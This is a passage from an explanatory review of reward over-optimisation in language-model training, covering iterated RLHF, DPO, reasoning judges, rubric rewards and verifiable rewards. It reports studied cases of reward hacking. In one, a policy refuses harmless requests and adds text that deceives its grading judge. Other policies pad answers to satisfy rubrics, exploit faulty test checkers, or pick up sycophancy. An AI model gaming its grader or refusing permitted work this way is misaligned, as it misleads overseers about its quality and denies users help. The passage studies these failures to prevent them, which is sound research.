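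Annotators clearly preferred the resulting policies to one trained only on the older data. But the new policies had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained two policies with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons all came from a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The other's came in equal parts from that model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Annotators preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. The test doesn't separate the effect of the weekly policies from that of best-of-n sampling. The researchers also thought their annotators had probably improved during the project, which would favour the newer data.

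The newer comparisons were harder to predict because good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. The final reward model matched annotators' preferences on 74% of held-out pairs from the original model, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the weekly policies.

More data also can't make up for asking annotators the wrong question. To find weaknesses in its models, Anthropic asked annotators to choose the *more* harmful of two responses to a harmful request. Their choices taught the reward model what to avoid but rarely what a thoughtful reply would look like, and some early policies trained with it recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues recommended asking annotators to choose the best response instead.

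### An estimate for several rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much repeated retraining could add. In one round, a policy that moves a distance *d* (the square root of the KL divergence) gains *d*(α − β log *d*) in gold reward. Suppose developers split the same distance into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of *d*/*k*, so its gain is

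$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k\right)$$

Adding up *k* of these gives

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta\,d\log k$$

Retraining therefore adds β*d* log *k* to the gain from a single round. The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round. It also assumes that distances add up across rounds, which roughly matches how the KL divergence grew in their PPO runs.

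With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.3 and *d* = 10, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 23.8 |

With a single round of feedback, the gain peaks at a distance of 10.3, so further training on the first reward model would add almost nothing. Collecting feedback in four rounds more than doubles the gain.

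The last row is not believable because the formula's slope is infinite at zero, which makes the total grow without limit as rounds get shorter. Gao and colleagues say that the estimate can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they did not determine.

Retraining leaves the α term unchanged, at α*d* = 10 in every row. Gao and colleagues link this term to random error in the scores. If each new reward model is as noisy as the last, every round loses the same fraction of its gain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to errors on unfamiliar responses, which new comparisons can correct.

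The assumption that α and β stay constant could be wrong in either direction. If developers pool the data from all rounds, later reward models should be more accurate than the first. But Anthropic's results suggest that later responses are harder to judge.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the annotators. In each of four rounds, it compared the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. A 70-million-parameter proxy reward model learned from these labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained on the proxy with PPO.

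In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences, however the data were combined. This included the case where the proxy was trained only on the latest round's comparisons, so the improvement did not depend on a larger dataset. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from all the rounds to keep the dataset the same size was only slightly better than using the latest round alone.

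Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With the small proxies, none of these methods did as well as pooling the data. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round could not recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their responses had become less varied, so later training had little variety to learn from. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

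This raises doubts about Gao and colleagues' estimate, which assumes that each round continues from the last. But in the example above, each of the four rounds stops at a distance of 2.5, far short of the peak, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, long enough to over-optimise. Continuing from the previous policy might work better if each round stopped sooner.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The experiment was also small. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Pooling therefore probably helped more here than it would help a company that already has hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

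### Updating after every batch

More frequent updates seem to make much better use of each label. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several update schedules at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a simulated annotator based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. One schedule collected every comparison from the starting policy. Another retrained both the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons. The schedule with the most frequent updates adjusted both after every 64.

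Asghari and colleagues' best method updated after every 64 comparisons and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a policy trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. That policy was the best checkpoint from its run, so training for too long does not explain the difference. They project a thousandfold reduction in labels at the million-label scale, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

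Fresh labels alone did not keep training stable. Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a number of batches and then collapsed. In these experiments, the training signal for a response was its predicted chance of beating another response, minus 0.5. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse. With a constant of 0.02, for example, responses with chances of 60% and 40% would get signals of 0.12 and −0.08 instead of 0.10 and −0.10.

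Deployed systems can also go wrong despite regular retraining. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes social chatbots that developers improved over many versions using new feedback. Version 12 won more than 70% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but users engaged with it less. The developers concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the traffic used to train that reward model. Engagement is also only a rough proxy for whether a chatbot is good for people.

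### Adapting the reward model without new labels

Human labels are slow to collect, so some methods use only what training already produces. Huang and colleagues, who described the policy that kept apologising, give the reward model information from the policy's last layer as well as its text. An added module selects the relevant information and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. At first the mix contains only the reward model's representation, and the policy's share gradually increases.

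After each policy update, the method pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It uses these pairs to train only the reward model's added module and final scoring layer. The loss combines the usual Bradley-Terry term with one that spreads out the scores within a group.

The table gives win rates from one set of experiments, in which the policies were trained with RLOO, a method closely related to GRPO. "Scoring layer only" means that the reward model learned from its own rankings but had no access to the policy's internal numbers.

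| Policy and task | Before training | Fixed reward model | Scoring layer only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, chat | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 22.6% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 42.3% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the policy's internal numbers. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the Llama policy's win rate fell to 26.4%. The full method raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama run, and the policy's answers became slightly shorter.

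The method produced better policies, but it may not have prevented over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues did not track a gold reward through training, so it is unclear whether quality would eventually have fallen. Training a reward model on its own rankings could also reinforce its errors. If an exploit gets the highest score in its group, the method treats it as the preferred response and trains the reward model to score it even further above the others.

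### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use an outside language model to look for exploits. In their method, Dynalize, this model reads 32 of the policy's responses every five training steps, along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that score above their group's average, since training is about to make those more common. If it finds a habit in responses to at least two prompts, it can write a penalty with a short description. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the current list, and the reward becomes

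$$r(x,y)-0.5\times\text{number of penalties triggered}$$

Each review can add at most one penalty, and Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on two tasks that a program can't grade. For clinical counselling, the reward model learned from psychologists' judgements, and a language model rated whole conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. For creative writing, the reward model learned from people's preferences between stories, and a language model rated new stories from 0 to 100.

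| | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the proxy reward kept rising while the ratings peaked and then fell. Dynalize made the decline much smaller and raised the peak, so early stopping could not have achieved the same result.

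The habits were easy to see once training had spread them. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The share grew the same way under Dynalize until a penalty covered the habit. In creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits even appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

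The same language model wrote the penalties and rated the results, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other models also rated the counselling conversations, and both gave Dynalize a lead at least as large. But no people rated the results, and the counselling comparison uses only one training run with penalties and one without. Dynalize also can't detect a habit until it is common enough to appear in a small sample.

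Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the counselling reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring response that triggered no penalties with a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the model. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%.

As before, ratings of a policy trained on the new reward model rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. The researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model and found mostly different habits, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." Many of the original penalties had been for long-winded replies, so the new comparisons may have led the reward model to overvalue short ones. Some old habits also returned, including asking several questions at once.

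This is weaker evidence against retraining than it may seem. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once, using labels from language models and the old reward model rather than from people. None of the new comparisons came from a policy trained on the new reward model, so its new errors went uncorrected. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that further rounds would have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

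### Mistakes that annotators keep making

New labels can't correct a mistake that annotators keep making. Anthropic told its annotators that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Another week of labels from the same people would mostly reflect the same preference.

Several rounds of training can compound such a mistake. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer an answer with an invented link to the same answer without it. With enough data, the version with the link settles at a score 0.41 points higher. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of including the link by about 58. The multiplier stays at 58 if every round restarts from the original policy. But if each round uses the previous policy as its new reference, the multiplier after four rounds is 58⁴, or about 11 million.

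Like other tests against a gold reward, the simulated experiments could not detect this problem. New feedback from real users can also introduce mistakes, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have done in the GPT-4o update.

Huang and colleagues' method cannot identify such mistakes, since its labels come from a reward model that learned from annotators. Dynalize is more likely to identify them because it uses a language model to decide what counts as a flaw. In a version of the counselling experiment with longer conversations, it penalised replies that called a patient's ordinary remarks "wonderful" or "powerful", the sort of praise that people tend to reward. But the model that applies the penalties receives only text, so it can't tell whether a link works.

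A penalty can also override annotators who were right. One penalty applied to counselling replies that introduced an observation with a phrase like "tell me if this misses the mark". A psychologist might have good reasons to prefer that phrasing, and penalising it could make the policy sound more certain than it should.

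## Do methods without a conventional reward model avoid the problem?

Developers can train a language model without first fitting a separate reward model to people's choices. They can train it directly on those choices, have another language model grade its responses, grade the responses against written criteria, or check them with a program. None of these methods rules out over-optimisation, because each can still reward a response for something other than its quality. Checking with a program comes closest, but only on tasks where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

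### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in 2023 from the exact solution to the RLHF training objective. Taking logarithms of that solution and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy π would be the best one:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

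*Z*(*x*), the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so *Z*(*x*) cancels out. Putting this reward into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chosen})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

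The term β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's *implicit reward* for a response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, but the same network serves as both the policy and the reward model. This removes the need for a separate reward network and for sampling responses during training. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

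If the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often and 69% of annotators prefer A, a conventional reward model would score A about 0.8 points higher than B. With β = 0.1, DPO reaches the same gap when the policy is about 3,000 (*e*⁸) times as likely to give A as B. Reinforcement learning with the same β would push the policy towards the same ratio, so a consistent annotator error does as much damage in DPO as in RLHF.

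### The same rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, over-optimise. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

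With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. Policies that were only weakly constrained to stay close to the reference policy did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so the decline did not require repeated passes through the same comparisons. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and began to decline almost immediately. The largest was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO.

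IPO's advantage probably comes from its loss. When a comparison has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens, so no value of β stops the policy from widening it. IPO instead penalises the squared difference between this gap and a fixed target. If the target is 1 and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, and it rises if the policy goes further.

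The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β log *d*), also fit these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d*, the form they used for best-of-n, fit about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that either formula is exactly right.

Developers could not easily predict the peak in win rate. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss predicted the win rate no better. A length correction changed the shape of the curve but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

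### How a policy can over-optimise without a scorer

In RLHF, training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. DPO uses no separate reward model and samples no responses from the policy during training, but over-optimisation can still occur. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to what the preference comparisons leave undetermined.

Take the earlier example with three responses, in which A is good, B is mediocre and C is a poor response that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose the data compares only A with B, and 55% of annotators choose A. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when A is about 7.4 times as likely as B. Both of these policies meet that condition:

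| | Probability of A | of B | of C | DPO loss | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Policy 2 has moved 3.2 nats from the reference policy. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning would subtract about 0.32 points for this shift, because the training algorithm samples C and compares C's new probability with its old one. The DPO loss contains no term for C, so it is the same for both policies.

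Training can drift towards C because the loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. A policy can lower its loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. If the chosen response drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.1%, the loss falls, and 14.9 percentage points of probability move to other responses. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences, all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

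A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is not always a bad sign. In the summary experiments, the win rate rose at first while these responses became less likely, and it fell only later.

### Later work on DPO

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found the same decline in longer runs of DPO and a variant called WPO, using a gold reward model to measure quality. One DPO summary degenerated into fragments of repeated questions about a boyfriend's birthday present.

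In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained larger models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest did not give the best policy.

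One proposed remedy, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. It then gives each response roughly the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, and rescales the results. Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. The lowest values are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.01, so after rescaling C has a probability of 1.4%. An exploit survives only if every policy gives it a high probability. PEPO is still vulnerable to these shared exploits, as are reward-model ensembles.

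With two or three policies, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. At its best, it won 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model. The chi-squared version of DPO described earlier won 70.7% and 82.8%, but its guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the data, and other models generated those in UltraFeedback. PEPO's own guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a limited list of prompts and responses, and the method generates answers more slowly. A language model also judged the comparisons, which matters in light of the next experiment.

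### Language-model judges

Some language-model judges write out their reasoning before they give a grade. This usually makes them more accurate on fixed tests, but a policy trained on their grades might still learn to mislead them.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, compared judges with and without reasoning. It adapted Gao and colleagues' gold-reward method, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. The gold judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and about 164,000 of its scores were used to train smaller judges built from Qwen3 models.

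The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then gave them higher rewards for scores closer to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues used each judge to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

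Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in their training, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and generally raised the peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to training with the largest judge did not prevent the collapse at any of the four penalty strengths tested.

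With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, scores still declined, though less severely than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

### What the gold judge was rewarding

The sudden improvement came from misleading the judge, not from better answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them used the same strategy. The policy declined harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. The judge's instructions already warned against manipulative responses. The researchers rewrote these instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge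 still gave such responses high scores.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing questions, above Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the harder technical questions. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used similar tactics and scored 90.8% on the creative-writing questions and 86.2% on the technical ones, almost level with o3 on both. The Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark.

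Agreement with the gold judge gave no warning. Liu and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which, on the scale used here, is 100 for identical scores and about 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's verdict on the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
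| Reasoning, 8 billion, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

The judge behind the 89.6% policy agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the best non-reasoning judge did. The imitation stage mattered far more than these small differences in agreement. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is valuable. Alternatively, the smaller judges may have copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so that a policy trained to mislead a smaller judge could also mislead the gold judge. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

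This result is a problem for every experiment that treats a model's scores as ground truth. If the gold score falls while the proxy reward rises, something has probably gone wrong, because a judge the policy was not trained against now rates its responses lower. A rising gold score is weaker evidence of improvement, since the policy may have found an error that both judges share. Higher gold scores are the evidence for many of the remedies described earlier, so researchers should also read the responses or collect human ratings. A second language-model judge may not be enough. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and a judge from another developer might have been harder to fool, but Liu and colleagues' benchmark tests did not include one.

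The exposure calculation described earlier might not have helped either, because a strategy that took hundreds of steps to develop may not have appeared in the starting policy's responses.

### Written rubrics

A rubric breaks quality down into separate criteria, such as "mentions the most common side effect" or "recommends seeing a doctor". A language-model judge decides whether a response meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

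$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *s*ₖ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and third earns 4/6, or 0.67.

Liu and colleagues tested whether rubrics could protect a non-reasoning judge from reward hacking. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used it both in its own training and when grading responses to train policies. The judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, higher than any judge's in the table above, but the policies still learned to hack the reward.

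Rubrics can fail because the judge applies them badly or because they leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (gpt-oss-120b). Three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

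Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and measured the share that all three graders rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted responses that met only half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for claims that were only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

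The rubrics were still flawed even with a better judge. When the three graders compared medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts if they used the rubrics, but the original model on 78.4% if they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 less relevant and 2.9 less concise.

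The rubrics rewarded such answers. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, and only 9% on things it should avoid or get right. Listing five facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses grew longer during training and contained more claims, including more false ones. They did not test whether rebalancing the weights would prevent this, and their graders were all language models.

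They also found a signal that could help developers decide when to stop training. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In every main run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three graders' scores, whereas the training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of the run.

### Changing the rubric during training

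A fixed rubric gives a policy a stable target to exploit. For example, if many rubrics reward a "well-organized" answer, the policy can satisfy them all by opening every response with a tidy summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the target less predictable by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step. All the responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

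Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from a stronger judge on a medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping about half the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points. The table compares peak scores with averages over the last 200 of 600 steps:

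| Stronger judge's score | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half dropped at each step | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout therefore made long training less harmful, but a developer who stopped at the peak would have gained little from it. Dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Even experts struggle to apply rubrics consistently. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating chatbot responses with a shared rubric.

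### A reward with visible weights

One advantage of rubrics is that developers can see what they are rewarding. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long document on how the model should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in experiments. Three language models each scored candidate responses on these criteria and also ranked the responses using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted sum of the scores predicted the rankings.

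The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weights fitted to Gemma 3's rankings rewarded it. The weight on sycophancy was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. In a conventional reward model, such a preference would be spread across billions of parameters, and developers would need a test like those used in sycophancy research to find it. Here, Gaebler and colleagues could see it in the sign of a single weight and change that weight.

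They measured the effect by asking models to rate a text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings for all three models. The penalty also worked on written arguments, although the training data contained only poems and solutions to maths problems. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

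The criteria can also keep a bias out of the reward. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, but those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric had a criterion about whether a response treated people differently, but none about which gender a job suited.

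These experiments optimised the reward only lightly. The researchers picked the highest-scoring response from a fixed set for each prompt and fine-tuned the model on those responses. They did not test a policy that kept writing new responses to raise its score, and they acknowledge that such a policy might exploit behaviour the rubric omits.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace both the reward model and the judge, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal proofs, factual questions with answers in a database, and games with a winner. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), this method has driven the recent progress of reasoning models.

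Baldo and colleagues note that rewards based on exact checks allow much longer training than reward models do. Unlike a reward model, an exact check is as reliable after a million training steps as after the first, so a higher average reward still means more correct answers. Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power used to train language models, in some cases as much as pretraining or more.

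But many checks are not exact. Suppose a task asks for a program that decides whether a number is prime, and the tests try 2, 7, 9 and 15. A program that answers "yes" to any number below 8 passes all four, although it is wrong about 4 and 11. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar shortcut. When asked to work out a general rule from labelled examples, models trained with automatic checks often list the label of each example instead of giving a rule.

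As in the exposure experiments, the incentive to use such shortcuts is greatest on hard problems. Imagine a policy that makes a genuine attempt at a hard problem 90% of the time and succeeds in 30% of those attempts. The other 10% of the time, it uses a shortcut that always passes the tests but is never correct. Overall, the policy passes 37% of the time and is correct 27% of the time. If training reverses the proportions, so that it uses the shortcut 90% of the time, it passes 93% of the time but is correct only 3% of the time.

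*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that when a program checks the answers, there is no reward hacking against a flawed reward model, and the only failure is an answer that passes without being correct. That is true, but it is the same problem, with the flaw in the checking program instead of the reward model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) planted realistic faults in programs that check maths answers, code and requests to use software tools. Simple optimisation methods exploited these faults to earn high rewards for mostly incorrect answers.

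A checker seems to do more harm when it wrongly accepts answers than when it wrongly rejects them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used tasks with exact rules for what a computer system should permit, then degraded the checker in seven ways. Across four of these degraded checkers, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with the size of the error when the checker was too generous as when it was too strict. A policy can exploit an undeserved reward, whereas a wrongly rejected answer mostly slows its progress.

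Developers can at least look for these faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends feeding the checker unusual inputs and comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter version. If the tests for prime numbers miss 4 and 11, a programmer can add them. Proof checkers such as Lean make shortcuts harder because they verify every step of a formal proof rather than a few sample cases.

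No such program exists for the two tasks Baldo and colleagues studied, clinical counselling and creative writing. They argue that reward models remain useful for these tasks because people's choices can reflect qualities that are hard to write down, even as criteria for a judge.
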